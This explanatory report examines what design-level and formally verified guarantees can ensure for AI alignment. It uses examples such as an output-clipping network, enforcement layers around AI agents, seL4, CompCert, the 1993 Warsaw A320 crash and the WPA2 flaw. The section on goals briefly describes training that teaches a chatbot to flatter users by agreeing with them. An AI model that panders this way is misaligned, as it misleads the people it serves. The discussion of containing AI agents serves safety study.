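# What architecture can and cannot guarantee for AI alignment

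## What an architectural guarantee is and what alignment asks for

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including in situations that nobody foresaw. Developers mostly attempt this by rewarding a system for good behaviour during training, testing it, and then training it further. In other branches of engineering, a designer can occasionally build a machine so that a particular failure cannot happen, and prove this before anyone switches it on. An architectural guarantee is a proof of this kind, based on how the system's parts fit together.

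Some prominent researchers expect this approach to make AI safe. LeCun (2024), a pioneer of modern neural networks, wanted future AI to be safe "By design, not by fine-tuning" (fine-tuning is additional training of an existing model). LawZero, a nonprofit led by Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, aims to make the most advanced systems "safe by design", and Fortune (2026) quoted Bengio as "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. But in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than a hundred contributors, Casper and Mindermann (2026) judged that such methods cannot yet support strong assurances about how frontier systems, the most capable ones, behave.

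How reasonable the hope is depends on what a design can guarantee, and several of the key words have loose everyday senses.

### Architecture, guarantees and what they rest on

Architecture means the fixed structure of a system, and it exists at three levels. Inside a neural network, the kind of learned program behind today's AI, it is the wiring, meaning which numbers feed into which others and by what formula. Between components, it is the division of labour, as when one program writes answers and another checks them. Around a model, it is the machinery between the model's outputs and the rest of the world, such as an enforcement layer that blocks any command from the model to delete files.

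A guarantee is a proved statement that a system has a given property whenever certain listed assumptions hold. Proving it requires a specification, which is a precise written statement of the property. Verification shows that the system meets the specification. Validation checks whether the specification captures the intent, meaning what the people who wrote it or rely on it want. A system can pass verification and still do the wrong thing if its specification doesn't capture the intent. The 1993 Warsaw air crash involved such a gap. A system is correct by construction when the way engineers built it ensures that it meets the specification, without relying on later tests.

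Every proof also has a trusted base, the parts and assumptions it takes for granted. An error in any of them can void the proof. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that an enforcement layer around an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software) lets only permitted effects through. Its trusted base includes the policy that defines "permitted", the proof-checking software and its compiler, a small piece of connecting code, and the assumption that every real effect passes through the layer. It does not include the AI model, so the proof does not depend on the model being trustworthy.

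*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) distinguishes four levels: the property people care about, the specification, the implementation, and reality. There is a gap between each level and the next. A proof that a program meets its specification closes only the gap between the specification and the implementation.

### Weights, training objectives and goals

A neural network is a long formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as text converted into numbers, passes through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them by small amounts to improve one measured quantity, the training objective.

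In one common procedure, which LeCun describes in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the model produces many outputs and people rate them. Training then adjusts the weights so that outputs like the highly rated ones score higher.

A goal, by contrast, is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not anyone specified it. For example, developers who train a chatbot with user approval as the objective presumably intend it to give helpful answers. But Casper and Mindermann note that this kind of training can teach a model to pander to each user's opinions, since people often approve of agreement. Flattery would then be the chatbot's goal, although it was neither what the developers intended nor the training objective.

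According to the same source, scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values frontier systems have, if any, so in practice much alignment research works only on making AI behave as intended. This report likewise defines a goal in terms of behaviour, without taking a position on what lies behind it.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which concerns what a model "wants to do", from authorization, which concerns what it "is permitted to do". The paper also notes that even a perfectly aligned model cannot verify where a piece of text in its input came from if the input does not carry that information. Some problems therefore need architecture around the model, however good its intentions.

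### A network that rates used cars

Suppose a network takes in a mechanic's report on a used car and puts out a mark from 0 to 10 for the car's condition. The inner layers compute some number $z$, which could be 7.2 or could be −340. The last layer contains no weights at all. It applies a fixed rule,

$$y = \min(10, \max(0, z)),$$

which turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 10 into 10. The proof that the mark stays in range takes one line: $\max(0,z)$ is never negative, and the smaller of that number and 10 is therefore neither below 0 nor above 10. Nothing in the argument depends on where $z$ came from. Random weights obey the range, and so do weights that a saboteur chose.

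A built-in limit guarantees that every output is acceptable. The obvious alternative is to penalise out-of-range marks during training, but according to *SOC-Net* (2026), such penalties reduce violations on data like the training data without giving that guarantee. Researchers have built much more elaborate versions of this kind of limit. HardNet-Cvx adds a final layer that moves the network's output into an allowed region, and *ShardNet* (2026) describes its constraint as holding "during and after training". The car network's last layer is about the simplest possible case, where the allowed region is a stretch of the number line.

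The mark is honest if it reflects what the report shows about the car. One set of weights gives every car a 7, another adds two points whenever the seller is a paying customer, and a third properly weighs the rust, the brakes and the mileage. The last layer allows all three because their marks all stay between 0 and 10. A last layer that enforced honesty would need a formula for the honest mark given the report, and that formula would make the rest of the network unnecessary.

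Even the guarantee on the range has a trusted base, because its one-line proof is about real numbers and computers only approximate them. After a numerical fault, such as dividing zero by zero, a program can produce the special value NaN ("not a number"), which common implementations of the clipping rule return unchanged. Hatfield-Dodds similarly criticizes proofs that treat computer arithmetic as exact. A programmer who anticipates this problem can easily fix it by checking for NaN and substituting 0.

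### Three kinds of guarantee

The car network's range limit is a guarantee **for all weights**, meaning that it holds for every input, whatever training does. An enforcement layer outside the model can provide the same kind of guarantee. Moon and Varshney's proof treats the AI as a source that may emit any action from a fixed menu, so it covers every model anyone could plug in. They claim that no method acting on the AI itself can provide such a guarantee, since each depends on learned behaviour. That seems too strong, because the car network's last layer is part of the network and its limit depends on nothing learned, though it guarantees very little. Moon and Varshney's guarantee is also limited, since it concerns actions crossing a boundary, and they place truthfulness outside its scope.

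A guarantee that holds for all weights can still depend on other conditions. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) enforces nonlinear limits by correcting the output in repeated small steps. Under certain regularity conditions, the method provably brings the output within any chosen tolerance of the limits, so the output may still violate them by up to that tolerance.

Other guarantees are **checked for one particular set of weights or one particular output**. For example, a buyer might want to know that more rust never raises a car's mark. Many possible weights violate this, but the weights that training produced may satisfy it. For a small network, a program may be able to prove that they do for every possible report. If the developers retrain the network, they have to redo the proof. Size is the main obstacle. Hatfield-Dodds judged in 2024 that even a model with a few billion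 weights, small by current standards, was far too large for verification tools to handle usefully.

Checking a single output is often much easier. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) describes AI systems that write mathematical proofs as a pair: a statistical proposer, which suggests a candidate, and a deductive verifier, which accepts or rejects it. If the verifier accepts a proof, the proof is correct, even if the proposer found it by a lucky guess. But the verified claim can be narrow. In the paper's coding example, the check confirms that a program, run on one given input, returns one given output within a set number of steps. Each other input needs its own check. Some questions have no verifier of this type. Whether a stated probability matches the true one depends on the world, so no calculation on the statement alone can settle it. Similarly, the number alone can't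 show whether a car's mark is honest, because the evidence about the car lies outside it.

Checking candidates also does not ensure that any of them is good. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, a design in which a fixed verifier questions the model about each answer. The protection against accepting wrong answers must hold whatever the model does, but the model's success at getting answers accepted is only an average over some range of inputs.

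The weakest of the three kinds of guarantee is that **training will probably yield acceptable weights**. It goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1984 work, which *A theory of the learnable* (2018) summarises. In Valiant's setting, a learning procedure might have at least a 99% chance of finding a rule that gives no false positives and misses at most 1% of positive cases. This is why it is called "probably approximately correct" learning.

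Modern versions bound the error on new cases by the error on the training cases plus a margin. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) starts from one of the simplest. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{average error on new cases} \;\le\; \text{average training error} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of independent training examples and $\Delta$ is the largest possible error. $P$ is the probability assigned to the final weights before seeing the data, so a network with more possible weight settings tends to have a smaller $P$ and a wider margin.

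Suppose the car example has 10,000 training reports, a largest possible error of 10 marks, $\delta$ of 1%, and equal prior belief in every possible setting. If the weights fit into 1,000 bits of storage, the margin is about 1.9 marks, which is rough but informative. With a million weights of 16 bits each, it is about 235 marks. No error can exceed 10 marks, so that bound is true but useless, or "vacuous" as researchers call it. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that the enormous number of weights makes useful bounds hard to get for large language models. Researchers have ways around this, such as treating a text as a sequence of tokens (word fragments) instead of counting each document as one example.

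Even a tight bound has two limits. It applies only if the new cars come from the same population as the training cars, but alignment is concerned with situations nobody foresaw. It also defines error as distance from the marks in the training data, so if car dealers supplied those marks, the bound shows that the network will probably reproduce the dealers' opinions. A guarantee about training can be far more ambitious. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that, under stated conditions, training a predictor designed to have no goals is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

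### Safety properties and liveness properties

Computer scientists also classify properties by what it takes to violate them. A safety property is a rule that some bad event never happens, and a liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) uses the example of a road junction, where a safety property is that the lights for crossing roads are never green at the same time, and a liveness property is that a red light eventually turns green.

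*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction exact. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of acceptable runs. If a run violates a safety property, there is a moment after which no continuation could make it acceptable. For example, once both lights have been green together, the rule against it has been broken for good. With a liveness property, every unfinished run can still be completed acceptably. For example, a driver at a red light can never be certain, from the wait alone, that it will not change.

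Safety and liveness also need different proofs. To prove safety, it is enough to show that the system starts in an acceptable state and that no step leads out of the acceptable states. Proving liveness usually means finding a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, in their sense, is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Enforcement layers are mostly good at the safety half, because they can block an action before it does harm but cannot produce a useful one. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties. For example, a car network that never returns a mark never returns one out of range. Such a network would not be aligned, because alignment requires a system to pursue what people intend.

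Engineers can turn some liveness properties into safety properties by adding a deadline. "The program eventually stops" is a liveness property, while "the program stops within a million steps" is a safety property that a simple counter can enforce. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) recommends building AI models that always halt, because no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program is aligned, and halting makes such questions easier to settle. But a program can stop on time and still give a terrible answer, and the paper states in its final remarks that guaranteed halting does not guarantee alignment.

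### Four questions for any guarantee

Claims that a design makes AI safe become easier to compare after four questions. The car network supplies short answers.

1. **Which property does the guarantee cover?** The mark lies between 0 and 10.
2. **Under which assumptions?** The computer carries out the clipping rule correctly, and the special not-a-number value never reaches it.
3. **What enforces the property?** The fixed last layer, whatever the weights.
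4. **What is left to training or to human judgement?** Training has to produce weights that give honest marks. People have to decide what an honest mark is, choose training examples that show it, and notice if the network has learned to please the sellers.

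## The verified kernel seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert

The proof about the car network took one line because the network's last layer does one simple thing. Most software does far more, and programmers usually rely on tests to check whether it works. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. In the late 1960s he started the correct-by-construction tradition by proposing that programmers develop a program and its proof together, using what the proof requires to decide what to write next.

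### Deriving a program together with its proof

Suppose a programmer wants to divide a whole number $a$ by a positive whole number $b$, using only addition and subtraction. The program should find a quotient $q$ and a remainder $r$ such that

$$a = qb + r \quad\text{and}\quad 0 \le r < b.$$

If $a$ is not negative, setting $q=0$ and $r=a$ satisfies every condition except perhaps $r<b$. So the program repeatedly subtracts $b$ from $r$ and adds 1 to $q$ for as long as $r$ is at least $b$. The equation $a = qb + r$ stays true after every step, because $(q+1)b + (r-b) = qb + r$. The loop must stop, because $r$ keeps shrinking and never goes below zero, and when it stops, $r$ is less than $b$, which was the missing condition. The programmer now has both a program and a proof. But the specification doesn't limit running time, so the program counts as correct even if it takes a billion steps to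 divide a billion by 1.

Larger programs need intermediate stages. In 1971 the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth described stepwise refinement, in which a programmer starts from a statement of what the program should do and makes it more concrete in stages. "Pick a free seat" might become "pick the free seat nearest the front", and then a loop through a list of seats. One version refines a more abstract one if it can do only what the more abstract one allows. Refinements chain together, so people can prove one small step at a time and still connect the final code to the original statement.

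Safety properties carry over from the abstract version to the concrete one, since the concrete version does only what the abstract version allows, but secrecy does not always carry over. For example, a specification that lets a program assign any free seat also allows a program that encodes one passenger's age in another passenger's seat number.

The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial turned refinement into an industrial procedure called the B method. Engineers write an abstract model and refine it in stages, and a tool lists every statement they must prove to show that each stage follows from the previous one. The best-known application is Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998 and runs without drivers. For its safety-critical software, engineers wrote about 115,000 lines of B and translated them into about 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. This took some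 27,800 proofs. A computer found more than nine-tenths of them unaided, and people had to guide the remaining 2,000 or more. The developers reported finding no bugs in the proved software afterwards, in testing or in service.

### The chain of proofs behind seL4

A kernel is the part of an operating system that decides which program runs next and which memory each program may use, so a bug in it can undermine everything that runs on top. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel kept as small as possible. It had about 8,700 lines of C code when a team in Australia finished proving it correct in 2009. The team designed the kernel with the proof in mind, wrote the C code by hand, and then proved it correct.

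The proof is a chain of refinements, and the kernel's scheduler, which chooses the next program to run, shows how it works.

1. **The abstract specification** describes what the kernel does without describing how. In the 2009 version, the scheduler could choose any program that was ready to run.
2. **The executable model** adds the data structures and algorithms, such as a search through the waiting programs in order of priority. The proof shows that the model never does anything that the abstract specification rules out.
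3. **The C code** implements the model. A second refinement proof shows that the code behaves as the model does, and therefore as the abstract specification allows.
4. **The binary**, the machine code that the processor runs, comes out of an ordinary compiler. For some versions of seL4, an automatic tool checks that this particular binary does what the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

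Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, roughly nine of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. As a result, the seL4 developers can say that the C code does what the specification describes "and nothing more". This rules out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data.

Further proofs derive security properties from the specification. An application running on seL4 cannot change data without authorisation (integrity), interfere with other applications' access to resources (availability), or learn their information without permission (confidentiality). These properties hold only if the system is configured correctly. For example, integrity between two applications fails if the configuration lets one write to the other's memory. Some versions of seL4 therefore have a verified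 start-up program that takes a written description of who may access what and configures the system to match.

The integrity proof does not depend on what the application is, so it would also hold for an AI model, whatever its weights, much as with the enforcement layers that Moon and Varshney studied. But the kernel only enforces permissions and does not check how an application uses them. If a model has permission to send email, seL4 will let it send fraudulent email.

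### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the trusted base in unusual detail. The main assumptions are these.

- **Hardware.** The processor works as the mathematical model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its normal operating conditions. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory falls outside the proof.
- **Low-level code.** About 340 lines of assembly, the human-readable form of machine code, are correct in the version for ARM processors. They handle tasks such as entering and leaving the kernel and managing the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data).
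- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it in a consistent starting state. The proof covers only what happens after that.
- **Other devices.** Some hardware reads and writes memory directly, without going through the processor. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or do not misbehave. This would matter for AI, since large models mostly run on graphics chips and similar hardware that does exactly this.
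- **Timing.** The confidentiality proof covers information that one program could pick up from the kernel's stored data, but not what it could infer from how long operations take.

The proof is also weaker in its treatment of virtual memory, the mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's memory. The kernel's own use of memory depends on this mechanism too. The developers had to work out by hand which conditions make this safe, and the proof checker cannot detect whether they missed one.

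The developers report that since 2009 nobody has found a case where the verified code departs from its specification. They have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. Versions without a complete proof, such as the multicore version, have also had bugs. This is the project's own record, but it covers more than 15 years, and the defects were in places where the list of assumptions suggested they might be. The developers still test the verified code, partly to check whether the specification describes the behaviour they wanted.

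### What CompCert proves

seL4's last link checks the compiler's output for one program. The CompCert project instead proved something about a compiler, so that the result covers every program it translates. CompCert compiles C, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes in verifying large software. The effort was considerable. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself.

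The main theorem is about refinement again. If CompCert successfully compiles a program, and the rules of C give that program a definite meaning, then

$$\text{behaviours of the compiled code} \subseteq \text{behaviours of the source program}.$$

Behaviour here means what an outside observer could see, such as the program's outputs and whether it ever stops. CompCert may reject a program. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, just as a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property.

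The condition that a program must have a definite meaning matters in practice. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as using a number that is too large for its type, and a compiler may do anything with a program that contains one. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe how this disabled a safety check in Google's Native Client, a system for confining untrusted code. A routine tidying of the source introduced an undefined operation, and the compiler, as the standard allowed, turned the check into an instruction that did nothing. A theorem like CompCert's would not have protected Native Client, because it does not cover programs with undefined behaviour.

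### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues tested the reliability of C compilers by comparing them with each other, so they didn't need to know the right answer for each random test. Their tool, Csmith, writes a random C program. Several compilers translate it, and each translated version runs and prints a checksum, a single number calculated from the program's final data. If one compiler's checksum differs from the majority, that compiler has almost certainly made a mistake. The comparison is valid only if the program has a single correct meaning, so most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding undefined behaviour while still producing varied code.

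"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year project in which researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others wrongly, and the commercial ones did both within a few hours. One version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 was treated as greater than 255.

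CompCert also had bugs, but in different places. Six made it silently produce wrong code, and all six were in the front end, the first stage of the compiler, which the proof did not yet cover. Two more made it produce invalid instructions for the PowerPC processor. CompCert put a number larger than 16 bits into an instruction that had room for only 16, because its mathematical model of the processor left out this limit. The proof was valid for the processor in the model, which differed slightly from the real one. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, caught the error. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes.

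Testing with Csmith found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, which rearrange code to make it faster and where all the other compilers had bugs. By early 2011 CompCert's developer had extended the proof to some of the faulty front-end code, and about six CPU-years of testing (the work of one processor running for six years) found no case where the new version produced wrong code. This is strong evidence, but the tests didn't cover the whole language, since Csmith's programs never used text strings or numbers with decimal points, among other things.

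### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Unlike a compiler, a distributed system runs on several machines that exchange messages over an unreliable network. Such systems are notoriously hard to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three that had machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, ran it under simulated network and disk faults, and checked whether bugs from one system also appeared in the others.

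"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs. Eleven involved the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. Three were in the tools that carry out or support the verification, and two were in specifications. Mistakes in protocols, the rules by which the machines agree with each other, are common in unverified systems. The researchers looked specifically for such mistakes in the verified protocols and found none in more than eight months.

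Many of the shim bugs were ordinary programming mistakes. Verdi's servers separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not check whether a client's text contained any, so a client could hide extra commands inside a single request. When saving a new copy of its data, Verdi also erased the old copy before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at that moment lost all the data. One bug involved a verified function. The proof covered the function's logic but not its memory use, which grew with its input, and a long enough list of missed requests crashed the server.

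The specification bugs were subtler. IronFleet's servers applied each request only once, even if the network delivered it twice. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this protection, and the modified program still passed verification because the specification did not require it. IronFleet's developers confirmed this but considered it a matter of how one defines the property. In Chapar, a check meant to catch inconsistent data tested a condition that the preceding line had already established, so it could never fail.

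All three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few for precise conclusions about verified software in general. But the same pattern appeared with seL4 and CompCert, and it keeps recurring. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random tests on a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program. The tests uncovered a buffer overflow in the supporting software that every program written in the proof language Lean depends on.

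### Proofs written by AI

For decades, the main obstacle to formal verification was the labor it required. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would remove much of that labor, since AI systems can write the proofs and a checking program will reject the invalid ones.

Large-scale results followed within a year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the startup Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data into part of a library to see whether it breaks. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, so the researchers turned each test into a statement about all inputs up to a set size, which Claude had to prove.

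EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs finish normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not give the same assurance. The proofs apply to the programs as compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and run as a single thread, doing one thing at a time. They assume a fixed amount of memory and rely on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system's behavior.

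The work took a few weeks. A Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the output at about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 per instruction. That is too much for a person to read, but the proof checker Rocq can check it all. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. Some of the proofs therefore apply to repaired versions of the libraries. For some targets, Claude could not find a proof.

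Because the proofs are about compiled programs, they don't require trusting the compiler, as with seL4's last link. But each proof covers only one compiled program. Most laptops and servers do not use RISC-V, and the same library compiled for another processor is a different program that needs its own proof. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs.

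The larger limitation is that a program can be wrong without crashing. An image library that turned every photograph black would pass the no-crash test. Claude also proved a more demanding property of the Linux kernel's version of zlib, that it follows the published standard for its compression format. This was possible because engineers had already written down in detail what a correct program should do, and few programs have such a specification.

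### Choosing what to prove

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should name the properties proved about software instead of calling it "formally verified". When verification was slow and difficult, the label alone carried some information, because hardly anyone would spend 20 person-years proving something trivial about a kernel, and other researchers studied the few finished projects closely. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine as closely. Chapar's check that could never fail shows how easily an empty claim can go unnoticed, even when experts write it.

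Tolmach and Klaus (2026) therefore argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is writing specifications and building accurate models. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in this being true, but the evidence from IronFleet and CompCert supports them. This bottleneck also affects proposals to use proofs for AI safety, such as the British government's Safeguarded AI programme, because making proofs easier to produce helps only people who can state what they want proved.

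Some parts of a system are much easier to specify than others. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and the user interface to its seat. Engineers can define precisely what an engine should do, but they have no formula for a comfortable seat. The closer a component is to the people who use it, the harder its requirements are to write down, and alignment is about what people want in situations nobody has described in advance.

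People can at least test a specification before relying on it. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that deliberately breaks a program, for instance by deleting a line, and then runs the verification again. If the broken program still passes, the specification may have left something out, as IronFleet's had. But this works only for requirements that the programmers built into the code, because a requirement nobody thought of has no line to delete.

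## The 1993 Warsaw crash and the WPA2 flaw

A specification-intent gap is any difference between satisfying a specification and doing what people intended. The requirement missing from IronFleet's specification did no harm, because the programmers had built in the protection anyway. But another gap contributed to a fatal air accident in 1993, and a third left most Wi-Fi devices open to attack until 2017, although researchers had proved the relevant protocol secure.

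### Nine seconds on the runway

An airliner slows down after landing mainly by using wheel brakes, spoilers (panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift) and thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards. Spoilers and reversers can be disastrous if they deploy fully in the air, so the Airbus A320 had a lock that kept them from deploying until its sensors showed the aircraft was on the ground.

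Engineers therefore had to define "on the ground". Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives their definition. The spoilers could extend only if each main landing gear carried at least 6,300 kg, enough to compress its shock absorber, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots (about 133 km/h). The reversers could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The pilots could not override the lock.

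On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw with 70 people on board as a storm front crossed the airport. Other pilots had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew flew about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the wings still produced so much lift that the left gear did not register contact until nine seconds and 755 metres later. Meanwhile, the pilots selected full reverse thrust and tried the brakes, without effect.

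The spoilers and reversers began to work once the left gear was firmly down. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, started about four seconds later. The remaining runway was too short and covered in water. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

The investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, against a limit of 10, and the crew could still have aborted the landing. But they also listed the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor and asked Airbus to consider an emergency override.

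Airbus had specified and tested this software but had not formally proved it correct. A proof would not have prevented the delay, because the rule itself caused it. The lock enforced the safety property that spoilers and reversers never deploy in flight, and this property held at Warsaw. But the devices also needed to work promptly after landing, and the rule did not ensure that. Engineers could have required weight on only one landing gear, but then a brief bounce on one side might have released the reversers while the aircraft was still flying.

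### A proof that stayed true

WPA2 is a security standard for Wi-Fi. A device and a router first perform a handshake, an exchange of messages in which they agree on a secret key. They then encrypt their data using the key and a counter that goes up with every packet. The encryption is secure only if no counter value is ever used twice with the same key.

A 2005 proof showed that WPA2's handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption is strong provided that no counter value repeats. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that a device could install the same key a second time, which reset the counter to zero. Counter values then repeated, and an attacker within radio range could decrypt traffic.

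The proofs contained no errors. As Vanhoef and Piessens explain, the key remained secret, as the 2005 proof guaranteed, but that proof did not model how the key was installed. The encryption proofs assumed that counts never repeat, and nobody had shown that the handshake ensured this. According to *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), researchers had closely examined the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently not together.

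Vanhoef found the WPA2 flaw while putting off work on another paper. Vanhoef was rereading familiar code and wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) built the first formal model detailed enough to detect the WPA2 flaw. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* uses this model to argue that the repaired protocol meets its security guarantees. This was a considerable achievement, since the standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, but it came three years after the flaw was discovered.

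In *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, the verification company Galois admits that people in its field are tempted to write "we have proved this protocol secure" when they have proved something narrower. If readers take a proof to be even slightly broader than it is, they can miss flaws that it doesn't rule out.

### The dispute over what a proof shows

Philosophers and computer scientists had argued about such failures long before 2017. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with an incident on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which the designers had not anticipated. Officials doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

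Smith argues that programmers work with a simplified model of the world, and write both the program and its specification in terms of that model. A proof can show that the program and the specification agree, but not that the model fits the world, so proving the warning system correct would probably not have made anyone think of the moon. Smith wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

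The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, and Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee how it will perform. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), the computer scientists Ardis, Basili and eight others called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that verification researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that some had, and that people should not pursue verification in the false belief that it provides such a guarantee.

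The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests, since both accepted that a proof cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) argues that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4 don't think this, since they publish their assumptions and still test verified code. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher and one of the ten signatories, later wrote in a column quoted on egdaylight's blog that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

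An older objection comes from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979). In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they pointed out that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it and use the result. Even with this scrutiny, Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, survived for eleven years. Proofs about programs are so long and dull that hardly anyone reads them, so De Millo and colleagues concluded that program verification was "bound to fail".

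Proof-checking software has largely resolved this objection for proofs, since nobody has to read a proof that a reliable checker accepts. But the objection still applies to specifications. People need to read and argue about them, because a checker cannot verify that the proved statement was the right one.

Defenders of formal methods reply that a written specification at least makes such an argument possible. Galois notes that ambiguities in a plain-language standard often become visible only when someone restates it formally, and that formal analysis had exposed a problem in an early version of WPA2 and led to an improvement. Smith concedes that trying to prove a program correct forces programmers to spell out their model, and that they often discover bugs as they do so. This is a good reply, but it applies best to assumptions that somebody has written down. Reviewers could have questioned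 the 6,300 kg in the A320's rule, but they would have had more trouble questioning how often WPA2 devices install a key, because the 2005 proof did not mention it.

### Four sources of the gap

A specification is too weak if it allows behaviour that people do not want, and too strict if it rules out behaviour that they do want. The properties proved for WPA2 were too weak to keep traffic private, and the A320's definition of "on the ground" was too strict for the landing at Warsaw. If $S$ is the set of behaviours that the specification allows and $I$ is the set that people intend, a perfect specification has $S = I$. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) uses essentially this definition and adds that no program can check the equation, because only the user knows $I$.

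Such mismatches have at least four sources.

- **A missing case.** Nobody required that a WPA2 device install each key only once. Smith gives a simpler example, a program that must split a number $C$ into factors $A$ and $B$ with $A \times B = C$. Given 14, it may return 1 and 14. If the programmer then forbids 1 as a factor, the program may return −1 and −14.
- **A wrong proxy.** Engineers often cannot measure the condition they care about, so they substitute one that they can measure. At Warsaw, the load on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels stood in for having landed. These normally go together, but for nine seconds they did not.
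- **A wrong model of the environment.** The early-warning system's designers overlooked the moon. CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor likewise left out a limit that the real chip had.
- **Disagreement about the intent.** Smith imagines a public that wants peace, a president who takes this to mean a strong defence, and so on down to a technician who has to write a program that reacts to a voltage on a wire. The program may do exactly what the technician intended and still not be what the public wanted.

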